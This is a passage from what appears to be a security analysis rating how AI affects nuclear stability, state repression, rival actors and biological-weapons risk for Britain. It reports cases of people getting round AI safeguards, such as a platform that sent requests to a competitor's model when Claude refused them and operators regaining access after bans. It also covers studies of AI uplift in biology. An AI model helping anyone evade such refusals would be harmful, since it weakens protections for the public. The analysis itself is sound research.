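Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, sees good arguments on both sides of the debate about AI and nuclear stability. He proposes that AI's effect depends largely on how confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state has little to gain from risky uses of AI in its nuclear forces, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a sudden attack may accept unreliable AI in exchange for speed.

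The clearest precedent is Perimeter, a Cold War Soviet system. Most accounts suggest that if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. It did not use AI, but it was meant to solve the problem Horowitz describes of how to retaliate after the leadership is dead.

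His argument implies that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, should be more tempted by automation than the United States. He adds that autocrats may also favour automation because a machine cannot disobey them.

Russia is a difficult case for the theory. It has one of the two largest and most varied nuclear arsenals, which should be relatively secure by SIPRI's reasoning. Yet it is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. The United States, by contrast, planned a crew for its new B-21 bomber. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest to its perceived weakness in conventional forces, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but if fear can also come from the conventional balance, analysts need a measure of confidence that does not depend on the behaviour they are trying to predict. They could use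 changes in alert levels, spending on hidden command posts or private statements by officers.

Uncrewed nuclear vehicles might reassure a small nuclear power, because they could stay at sea or in the air for months without returning to a vulnerable base. But an accident would be more dangerous with nobody on board to intervene. Horowitz expects most governments to reject these vehicles because they want to keep control of their weapons.

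He also warns that staff who trust AI too little could miss its correct advice that an alarm was false. He thinks the most dangerous time is early on, when enthusiasm for the software exceeds its abilities.

If Horowitz is right, it is in Britain's interest for both Britain and Russia to be confident in their nuclear deterrents. Sensors in the GIUK gap could protect British missile submarines by revealing Russian submarines that try to follow them. But the same sensors could also find Russian missile submarines, and Russian leaders might respond by keeping other weapons on higher alert.

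### Russia's different idea of deterrence

Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russia and the West mean different things by deterrence, whereas the discussion so far assumes they mean the same thing. In Western usage, deterrence mostly means threatening to respond if the opponent acts. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". It covers military and non-military action in peacetime and war, and it can include acting first to limit what an opponent does.

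Russian doctrine also values ambiguity. Russia's 2024 policy on nuclear deterrence calls for keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation, whereas Western strategists generally prefer to make their intentions clear. The Russian concept of "reflexive control" means shaping the information an opponent receives so that its own reasoning leads it to the choice Russia wants.

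Suppose that during a dispute over the Baltic, Russia moves some Iskander launchers out of their garrisons as a warning. British software that has learned to associate dispersal with preparations for war might report that an attack is likely. NATO then disperses its own aircraft, and Russian software classifies this as confirmation of hostile intent, even though neither program has malfunctioned. Reflexive control adds a further danger, because a Russian planner who knew which signs the British software relied on could produce them deliberately.

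Zatsepina concludes that, in present conditions, more AI will not bring more stability. She studied doctrine, official statements and other scholars' work, and makes no claim about what AI Russia has put into its nuclear forces. Her argument supports the view that AI could cause misreading, but can't show how often it would. People also misread Russian doctrine without AI. Her examples include Western analysts who assumed, without support from Russian doctrine, that Russia planned around a gap between its low-yield nuclear weapons and America's. A model trained on Russian military writing in the original language might do better than a hurried officer who had not read it.

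She also says the stabilising uses of AI depend on conditions such as transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust. These conditions matter for helping two governments communicate, but much less for checking one's own radar for faults. To test a British system for the problem she describes, the Ministry of Defence could run it on past Russian exercises and crises and compare its interpretations with those of Russia specialists.

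### What nuclear states are known to be doing

All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military AI, according to SIPRI. Much less is known about where these two efforts overlap, and most of the public evidence is American.

Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's use of AI, and that the Pentagon is more interested in using it for planning, intelligence and office work. They mention progress in protecting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) against cyberattack. The US Air Force also wants a single AI interface for its ageing Minuteman III missiles, whose maintenance data is scattered over about 60 systems (TechRadar, *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles*). Such a tool could keep more missiles working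 but would have no role in deciding to fire them.

A project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) comes closer to the decision. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals that closed in September 2026, DIU asked companies for software that combines radar, satellite and intelligence data on space and missile threats. The software should deliver results within five seconds of the data's arrival, ideally within two, and include confidence scores and a record of sources, which would help an officer check the results. But it should also be able to feed automated command systems directly. The call shows how warning and response could move closer together without any decision to automate a nuclear launch. It is not evidence that AI is entering nuclear command, because DIU describes a tool for missile threats in general.

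Some claims about American nuclear command go further than the documents they cite. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, quotes the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review as planning "advanced [including AI-enhanced] decision support", but the words in brackets are Johnson's addition. His main evidence that AI undermines deterrence is two fictional wars over Taiwan, one of which goes from a collision at sea to a limited nuclear exchange within 48 hours. These stories help identify weak points, but they assume that both governments let their machines determine how fast the conflict moves.

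Zatsepina cites research suggesting that Russia's armed forces are pursuing AI for surveillance, command support and damage assessment related to nuclear forces. Experts from a Russian Defence Ministry research centre wrote in 2021 that AI should "definitely" support decisions on the use of strategic nuclear forces, with officials making the final choice. Russian leaders have reasons to exaggerate their progress, and the details are secret. China's nuclear build-up is easier to see, and SIPRI thinks one probable cause is concern that increasingly autonomous American conventional weapons could threaten China's ability to retaliate. If so, AI has already affected deterrence because China fears what these weapons may be able to do later.

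Several of these states, including Britain, have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. These pledges mostly address the first route, but the evidence suggests that the second and third are more pressing before 2031.

### The ratings for the British example

| Scenario | National impact | International impact | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Submarine detection, loss:** AI lets Russia track British missile submarines on patrol, and Britain can no longer count on being able to retaliate | Severe | Significant | Remote chance (1–5%) | Moderate |
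| **Russian fears, loss:** Russia keeps more nuclear weapons ready to fire, or loosens its controls on them, because it fears AI-enabled strikes | Significant | Significant | Unlikely (25–35%) | Low |
| **Nuclear use, loss:** Russia or a NATO country uses a nuclear weapon against the other side, and would not have done so without AI | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Remote chance (0.2–1%) | Low |
| **Early warning, gain:** AI exposes a false missile warning that would otherwise have reached the leaders of a nuclear-armed state | Significant | Significant | Unlikely (25–35%) | Low |

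The first scenario would leave Britain open to nuclear threats for years, because it could not quickly replace its submarines. The national impact is "severe" rather than "catastrophic" because Russia would still have to fear American and French retaliation. Confidence is moderate because the physical limits on underwater communication are well understood but navies keep their successes secret.

Russian fears are a more likely problem, since Russia would only have to believe that AI threatens its nuclear deterrent. Ukraine's drones have already reached Russian bombers, and Russia's 2024 doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. The likelihood is not rated higher because AI would have to make a real difference to Russian policy, which American missile defences, hypersonic weapons and the war in Ukraine also shape.

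The estimate for nuclear use adds up three paths:

- The escalation row gave a 2% chance that AI causes a major war between NATO and Russia. If one such war in ten became nuclear, this path would contribute 0.2%.
- If there is a 3% chance of a major war that AI did not cause, and a 2% chance that AI then tips it into nuclear use, the second path contributes 0.06%.
- If there is a 5% chance that AI sends a serious false alarm to national leaders, and a 1% chance that they launch because of it, the third path contributes 0.05%.

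The total is about 0.3%. Most of it comes from the first path, so it depends mostly on how often a major war would become nuclear, and nobody has direct evidence about that. If three in ten such wars did, the total would be about 0.7%, still in the same band. The first path also begins with the war in the escalation row, so the likelihoods in the two rows overlap.

The impact of better warning is rated only "significant" because leaders or their staff would probably catch a false alarm without AI. In the rare case where they would not, better warning would prevent catastrophic harm. Confidence is low because governments rarely disclose false alarms, and an alarm that AI stops early may leave no public trace.

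Submarine detection also belongs on the watch list, because a remote chance of it in the next five years says little about the 2040s.

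## Rating repression at home and its export

Repression is a government's use of violence, imprisonment, threats, surveillance or censorship against its opponents or people it suspects of becoming opponents. Most victims are the government's own citizens. The analysts in London still include repression alongside submarines and missiles because armies, police forces and intelligence services use much the same tools, and companies sell those tools to governments abroad.

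| Tool | Military use | Use against a population |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Finds vehicles in drone video | Recognises faces and alerts police to crowds |
| Data fusion | Puts radar, video and intercepted signals on one map | Links camera footage, phone data and police files |
| Language models | Search intelligence reports | Search posts and messages for dissent |
| Prediction | Estimates where an enemy unit will go | Scores how dangerous a person might be |

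*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes how closely policing and ordinary administration can overlap. The "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district drew on at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. It deals with rubbish and illegal parking, and also shares video with the police. A company could truthfully sell such a system abroad as traffic management.

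Britain also has a strategic interest at stake. Experts told Black and colleagues that AI could strengthen authoritarian governments while weakening democracies' politics and will to fight. That would leave Britain with more rivals and fewer partners.

### How AI could help a government repress

Watching a population used to take a lot of labour. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers in a country of 16 million people. Suppose a city's residents send 10 million messages a day, and an officer can read 1,000 a day. Reading everything would take 10,000 officers, but if software picks out the most suspicious 0.1%, ten officers can read those.

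Prediction is less reliable, but a repressive government may not mind. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are planning a protest, and software flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else, or 990 planners and about 100,000 other people. A fair court could do little with that list, but the police could question everyone on it and frighten the rest of the city. In Xinjiang, a region where the Chinese government has detained many members of the Uyghur minority, early versions of one police system wrongly classed some people as high-risk. According to Ryan and colleagues, police had orders to follow the system without question.

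Surveillance can intimidate people even when it works badly. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) notes that governments exaggerate their abilities in order to appear more powerful. For example, Chinese police had smart glasses with facial recognition that could identify people only after they stood still for several seconds.

AI now does much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. ASPI reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still need people to interpret satire, coded language and minority languages. Censorship also applies to AI training data. A 2025 Chinese standard requires developers to exclude any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable".

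In the courts, AI can make officials less willing to use their own judgement, because agreeing with the software is easier. If the Shanghai prosecutors' system recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and send an approval form to a senior official.

Ryan and colleagues relied on Chinese media, procurement documents and official announcements, and did not check these sources' claims in detail. They warn that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate. The study is therefore better evidence of what the Chinese government wants than of how well its systems work.

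### What happened when Chinese police bought facial recognition

The most informative measurements come from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local government purchases of facial recognition. The purchase records came from a database of almost three million government contracts and included about 28,000 that police and other security agencies had signed with AI companies.

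Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), purchases later rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that police were mainly reacting to it.

Finding out whether the technology worked was harder. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. The researchers solved this problem with weather, which the police can't control:

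1. They found the local weather conditions that made unrest more likely, especially on days with unrest elsewhere in China.
2. They measured how much facial recognition the police in each area had already bought.
3. They compared how strongly the same kind of weather affected unrest in areas with more and less of the technology.

One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, for example from eight extra incidents to about six. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that unrest fell simply because the areas with police AI were richer or better run.

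The design is strong, but the estimate is imprecise. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. News reports may also miss unrest, although the results were similar for kinds of unrest that Chinese censors probably treat differently. The purchases date from before police could use modern language models, so the effect today could be larger.

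The study also found that AI companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression inside China can therefore strengthen a sector that competes with Britain's. But Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its progress in AI.

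### Who buys surveillance abroad

A second study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country.

| Seller | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
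|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, but they also buy more of other advanced technologies. Weak democracies and autocracies bought unusually large amounts of surveillance AI relative to their other high-tech imports. China was the supplier in about 26% of their deals, compared with 9% of mature democracies' deals.

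Weak democracies and autocracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest at home. The researchers found no such pattern for other advanced technologies or among mature democracies. Uganda's government used facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei to crack down on dissent after protests, according to a news report summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021).

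The data count deals, so a trial in one airport can weigh as much as a national network. They also come largely from company announcements, and American firms might not publicise sales to autocrats, although the results were similar with the United States excluded. The more serious problem is that the data do not show whether purchases from China caused the decline in democratic institutions that coincided with them. A leader who has decided to crush the opposition may buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year.

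### Repression without AI

Autocrats repressed their opponents effectively long before they had AI. In January 2026, Iranian authorities responded to protests by killing thousands of people, with some estimates as high as 30,000, and imprisoning about 50,000. The government also cut off nearly all internet access for 20 days, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), a report by the American organisation Freedom House. A shutdown stops protesters from organising, but it also leaves police with fewer posts and messages to analyse. Guns and the shutdown may have done far more than AI to suppress the protests.

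Global trends don't isolate AI's effect either. Vesteinsson reports that internet freedom has fallen for 16 years in a row. Freedom House (2026) found that 21% of people live in countries it rates as free, down from 46% two decades ago. Both declines began before facial recognition was widely available, and coups and wars contributed to the second.

Surveillance cannot always save a government. The Stasi failed to prevent the fall of the Berlin Wall. In Bangladesh, Sheikh Hasina's government used extensive censorship and surveillance and cut off the internet during the 2024 uprising, but protesters still forced her from power.

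Some regimes may also distrust AI or use it badly. A leader who fears criticism has reason to worry about a language model that might produce it, and China's rules on training data burden its developers. Officials who are afraid to contradict a machine will not correct its mistakes. Over time, people may hide their views from the cameras, leaving the leader knowing less about what they think.

Dissidents can use AI as well. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) describes activists who built facial recognition tools to identify police officers who concealed their identities at protests. Translation tools and satellite images can help investigators document abuses. But the police still have more power, because they have national identity databases and can arrest an activist who publishes an officer's name.

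These objections are good reasons to rate AI as strengthening existing repression rather than as its main cause. Ryan and colleagues similarly conclude that AI worsens existing threats in Chinese courts, which acquitted only 418 people in 2024, rather than creating new kinds of threat. Even so, this can harm many people in a country of 1.4 billion.

### Soldiers who refuse, and coups

Governments that use force against their own people need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

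AI could reduce the number of people who have to agree to a plot. Suppose a plot fails if any one of 20 commanders refuses to take part, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that none refuses is 12%. If autonomous weapons and software replace 17 of the commanders, the chance rises to 73%. Someone who controls the software might also train it to obey one person without other officials knowing.

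The calculation is exaggerated in some ways. Commanders watch one another, and many join whichever side seems to be winning. Machines need people to arm, fuel and repair them, and after a coup the new rulers still have to make millions of people cooperate. AI could also help governments detect plots, which would protect elected leaders as well as dictators. A dictator may refuse to build an army of machines for fear that one disloyal administrator could take it over.

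No known coup has depended on AI, so the argument rests mostly on reasoning. Beraja and colleagues provide the closest evidence, though it is modest. They found that Chinese police forces hired fewer officers one year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. AI had apparently replaced some patrols, which is very different from replacing the troops needed to seize a capital.

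### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also refuse a government's demands. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department in January 2026 to require that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared its model a supply chain risk, and the department later ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

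The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor and argued that such restrictions could compromise military operations. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

The courts have disagreed. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. The majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters,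 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, and Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon asked only for freedom to do what the law allows, so the dispute does not show that it planned mass surveillance. But older laws may permit surveillance that used to be too expensive to conduct on a large scale. There is some basis for this concern. Vesteinsson reports that American federal agencies extensively monitored online activists who opposed immigration enforcement in Minnesota, but does not say whether the agencies used AI.

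A supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard if the government can find another supplier. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that Anthropic's rival OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action. Even so, Anthropic could refuse in public and sue, whereas Chinese law requires companies to censor their own users. British analysts should therefore ask which limits on surveillance come from law and which depend on contract terms that the next supplier might not insist on.

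### Counting harm to other countries' citizens

Mass imprisonment is one of the worst things AI might help a government do, but it can get a low rating on RAND Europe's scale because a foreign government could imprison a million of its own citizens without putting Britain at any disadvantage.

The analysts could raise the rating by arguing that repression eventually causes wars or refugee crises. This would hide a moral judgement inside a doubtful forecast. It is clearer to keep the rating for British interests and add a second scale, which counts harm to people wherever they live:

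| Level | Harm to people |
|---|---|
| Limited | Up to 10,000 people lose their liberty for a year or more, and fewer than 100 die |
| Grave | More than 10,000 people lose their liberty for a year or more, or at least 100 die |
| Extreme | More than 1 million people lose their liberty for a year or more, or more than 10,000 die |

The limits are a matter of judgement, and the scale leaves out the fear felt by people who stay silent and remain free. Nobody can count the protests people decided not to hold, so analysts can describe that fear in a note instead.

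As with likelihood, only the difference that AI makes should count. Suppose AI had led police to 5% of the 50,000 people imprisoned in Iran's crackdown, or 2,500 people. The harm from AI would be rated "limited", although the crackdown as a whole was at least "grave".

### The ratings for the British example

| Scenario | National impact | Harm to people | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
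| **Exiles, loss:** A foreign government uses AI to identify at least 100 critics living in Britain, and threatens them or their relatives | Significant | Limited | Likely (55–75%) | Low |
| **Exports, loss:** A government uses imported AI to defeat a protest movement that would otherwise have won major concessions, and imprisons 20,000 more people as a result | Significant | Grave | Unlikely (25–35%) | Low |
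| **Mass detention, loss:** A government imprisons more than 1 million people whom it could not have found or controlled without AI | Significant | Extreme | Remote chance (1–5%) | Low |
| **Coup, loss:** A group seizes power in a NATO country with the help of AI, would have failed without it, and leaves the alliance too weak to defend the Baltic states | Severe | Grave | Remote chance (under 0.2%) | Low |
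| **Exposure, gain:** Investigators use AI to reveal a secret detention programme, and the government releases at least 1,000 people | Significant | Limited | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Low |

The national scale gives the same rating, "significant", to threats against 100 exiles and the imprisonment of a million people abroad. Mass detention is rated that high only because it works against Britain's declared aim of promoting human rights. The second scale rates the two cases differently. It measures the gain from releasing prisoners by the harm that the releases would reduce.

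Threats to exiles are likely because language models make it easy to search and translate what exile communities write. Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese government is developing tools to monitor Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, and wants to use them in countries along its Belt and Road trade routes. This evidence is not directly about Britain, and victims may keep quiet to protect their families, so confidence in this rating is low.

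The export scenario is less likely because it requires AI to be the deciding factor. In the Chinese study, AI weakened one cause of unrest by a quarter, but a protest movement's success also depends on the economy, the opposition's unity and the army's loyalty. Mass detention on the scale of the third scenario is rarer still, and governments have carried it out without AI.

The analysts can estimate the chance of a coup from history. No army has seized power in a NATO country since Turkey's did in 1980. If such a coup now happens about once in 50 years, the chance of one within five years is roughly 10%. If one in 20 of these coups would have failed without AI, and one in five of those crippled the defence of the Baltic, the chance of this outcome would be 0.1%. The harm is "grave" because new military rulers often imprison their opponents. After the 1980 coup, the Turkish authorities detained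 hundreds of thousands of people.

The gain is unlikely because governments can ignore exposure. AI may help investigators find a hidden prison in satellite images, but the government can still refuse to release the prisoners.

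## Adjusting the ratings for actor and type of competition

The repression ratings changed once the analysts counted harm to people outside Britain. Other ratings can change as much, or reverse, for a different actor. In the row for mass and lethality, for example, the analysts recorded a gain for Britain if NATO could hit twice as many Russian targets in the first week of a war. The same change would be a loss for Russia. Estonia would gain more than Britain, because the war would probably take place on its territory, but it would also suffer first if Russia responded by planning to attack sooner.

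The analysts in London need these other ratings to predict what rivals and allies will do. They keep the wording of the effect fixed and look at five features of each actor:

- its resources, including money, people and computing power;
- its dependence on foreign suppliers;
- its geography;
- whether it has nuclear weapons;
- how much risk its leaders will accept.

If two actors on the same side get different ratings, at least one of these features should explain why.

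### Superpowers, middle powers and small states

Black and colleagues treat the United States and China as the only superpowers. Both have the resources to develop almost any kind of military AI and to survive a few expensive failures. But they have the most to lose when a technology becomes cheap, because smaller opponents can then close part of the gap.

Middle powers, such as Britain, Japan and Turkey, can't build everything themselves, so their ratings depend heavily on suppliers. A British gain that relies on American software is smaller if the United States could withhold it in a war it did not support. The ratings also depend on whether a country has its own nuclear weapons. AI that finds submarines directly threatens the British and French deterrents, but it would harm Japan only indirectly, because Japan relies on American nuclear protection.

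Geography often matters most for small states. A government that only has to defend its own territory can design its AI for one opponent and one landscape. Drones can also make up for a shortage of soldiers and room to retreat. But mistakes are riskier for a small state, since one failed project may use up much of its budget for new equipment.

To compare countries, the study used the 2024 Global AI Index, which covers AI in general. The index ranked the United States first, China second, Singapore third and Britain fourth. Britain placed this high despite ranking only 24th for infrastructure, which includes computing power.

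More recent evidence also points to this weakness. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) found that European companies' models were 6 to 12 months behind the best and that Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. It warns that the European Union may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and relative economic and strategic marginalisation. Britain is outside the EU, but its forces face a similar choice.

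A lead in AI models protects a state less if its rivals can use those models too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a defence researcher in China who used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences. The researcher went through 12 versions and, partway through, changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the researcher was also running another model on an internal network. In a separate case, Russian hackers stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. These cases show that a state can close part of a gap through covert access and theft, but they don't show how much.

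Rankings of civilian AI are also a poor guide to what an army at war will do. Ukraine is not among the 15 countries in the study's table, yet Black and colleagues found that it had adopted military AI faster than almost any other country. The analysts should therefore choose a measure that fits the effect. Computing power matters for large decision-support systems, but the supply of motors, batteries and trained crews may matter more for cheap drones.

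### Democracies and autocracies

According to Black and colleagues, democracies tend to attract skilled people and have more allies to share technology with. But democracies are also more exposed to forged videos during elections, and privacy concerns limit the data they can use. Autocracies can compel companies to help the armed forces, and leaders who doubt their soldiers' loyalty may find autonomous weapons attractive for use both at home and abroad.

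Autocracies have weaknesses too. Besides having officials who are afraid to correct mistakes, some keep rival security forces to guard against coups, which makes it harder to combine data. Even in China, commentators have complained of slow progress in joining civilian and military research.

Ukraine and Israel, both democracies, have introduced military AI unusually quickly because they were at war, so analysts should not assume that autocracies accept more risk. To judge how much risk a government will accept, they should consider what it expects to lose by waiting.

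### Companies

A company has no territory to defend, and its rating depends mainly on whether it controls something that others need. Its interests also differ from those of any government. For example, a treaty limiting autonomous weapons might be a gain for a small state and a loss for a company that makes them. The treaty could even be a gain for a large manufacturer if smaller competitors could not afford the required tests.

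Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a supplier can refuse a government's terms. Companies also decide which civilian organisations get their most capable products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, which is less restricted. An American company can therefore decide whether a British laboratory or security firm gets Mythos.

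Companies can also see misuse that governments might miss. Anthropic found the Chinese air-defence project by investigating how customers used its product. Such findings can help Britain if the company shares them, but it chooses what to publish.

### Armed groups and proxies

An armed group usually has far fewer people and much less money than a state. But it may have no cities or bases that an opponent can threaten, and its leaders may accept failures that would bring down a government. A proxy, which is an armed group that a state supports, can also draw on that state's weapons, money and technicians.

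Black and colleagues give several examples of proxies using drones, all from 2024 or earlier. The Houthis, who control part of Yemen, used Iranian drones against Saudi Arabia and in the Red Sea, and Hezbollah and Hamas used drones against Israel. A sponsor that controls a proxy's AI software could gain more control over the group and still deny responsibility or blame an attack on a malfunction. The group would become more powerful but less independent.

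Some groups may no longer need a sponsor to write the software. Anthropic found a small team in Russia using Claude to develop drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team trained its software on combat footage from Ukraine and tested it on real circuit boards. Anthropic judged that they were freelancers rather than a state body, although they claimed to have government funding and had ties to a university. The case suggests that an armed group might need to recruit only a handful of specialists, though these were skilled engineers, and tests on circuit boards don't show that a drone would work in combat.

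AI can also help a group to plan. Black and colleagues mention propaganda for recruiting and fundraising, and software that predicts how security forces will respond to an attack. There is better evidence of AI's use in cybercrime. In one extortion campaign that Anthropic investigated, criminals stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. An armed group could use the same methods to raise money or study a target. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they are weak evidence of how common such campaigns are. Police and intelligence services can also use AI to find patterns that reveal a plot.

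### Help with biological weapons

The greatest concern is that AI could help a group do something it cannot do today. A contagious biological weapon could kill far more people than the group could kill with bombs or drones. Non-state groups have carried out biological attacks before, on a much smaller scale. *how to solve ai biosecurity* describes how the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella in 1984. Hundreds of people fell ill, but nobody died.

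In 2024, Black and colleagues cited early evidence, including RAND's own research, that fears about AI and biological weapons were overstated for the language models of the time. That finding is now mainly of historical interest, because the models have improved greatly and most of the early studies tested written plans rather than laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, went further by putting people in a laboratory. They gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading language models without the usual safety filters. The researchers then counted how many completed the three core tasks:

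| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

AI gave no clear advantage, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large one. The result is statistically compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. Participants with AI tended to get further before they failed.

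Besides lacking hands-on skill, participants often received wrong advice from the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined one task using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 29 used a suitable combination and method in their final attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes in that advice, so a new trial might find that AI helps more.

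AI already makes a clear difference to computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study, found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

Developers now take the danger more seriously than the early studies did. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) judged that its latest model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the next version could not replace those experts either. Most participants in one test of that version said they could not have finished in time without it, but no team's plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) similarly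 found that OpenAI's model was highly capable in biology but not a distinct leap over earlier ones.

These results don't mean that an armed group could carry out an attack, because it would still need materials, a place to work, a way to release the weapon and enough secrecy to avoid arrest. But *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route requires only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on attackers' inexperience.

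Company safeguards help, but they can change quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology. Users can also look for another supplier. Anthropic's misuse report describes a platform for researchers that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. The operator regained access to Claude within days after Anthropic banned its accounts.

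All five of the report's biological cases involved working scientists. None belonged to an armed group, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. So the public evidence of risky use so far concerns people who already have training, while the evidence about novices comes from tests.

### From alliance to peace-making

The table follows Black and colleagues' types of competition from cooperation to war and back to peace.

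| Type of competition | Possible benefit of AI | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Translation software speeds up work in a multinational headquarters | Allies with different rules on human control struggle to fight together |
| Training partners | Simulators help foreign forces learn faster | A partner misuses the tools and damages the supplier's reputation |
| Resilience | Software sends emergency supplies where people need them most | An attacker corrupts a system on which everyone relies |
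| Hostile acts short of war | Commercial satellite images reveal a saboteur without exposing secret sources | The attacker blames a software fault |
| Deterrence | A rival sees that an attack would meet a fast response | The rival also learns what countermeasures to develop |
| Crisis | Leaders get a clearer picture sooner | Forces move before diplomats can talk |
| Conventional war | Forces find and strike targets faster | The losing side turns to weapons of mass destruction |
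| Nuclear war | Leaders get more accurate information | Errors or cyberattacks corrupt the information |
| Peace-making | The UN consults many people at once, as it has in Libya | Deepfakes undermine the talks |

Speed is the clearest example of a quality that can help in war but do harm in a crisis. Suppose planning software lets NATO move a brigade to Estonia in two days instead of six. In a war, saving four days could get the brigade there before a town falls. In a crisis, governments often deliberately slow their forces to leave time to work out what has happened and negotiate. Russia has several chances to make a concession if the brigade moves in stages over six days, but its commanders may assume that an attack will follow if the brigade arrives in two.

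Ministers can act more slowly than the software allows, so the analysts should check whether ministers could pause or reverse the move, and whether Russia could tell if they did.

### One effect, four actors

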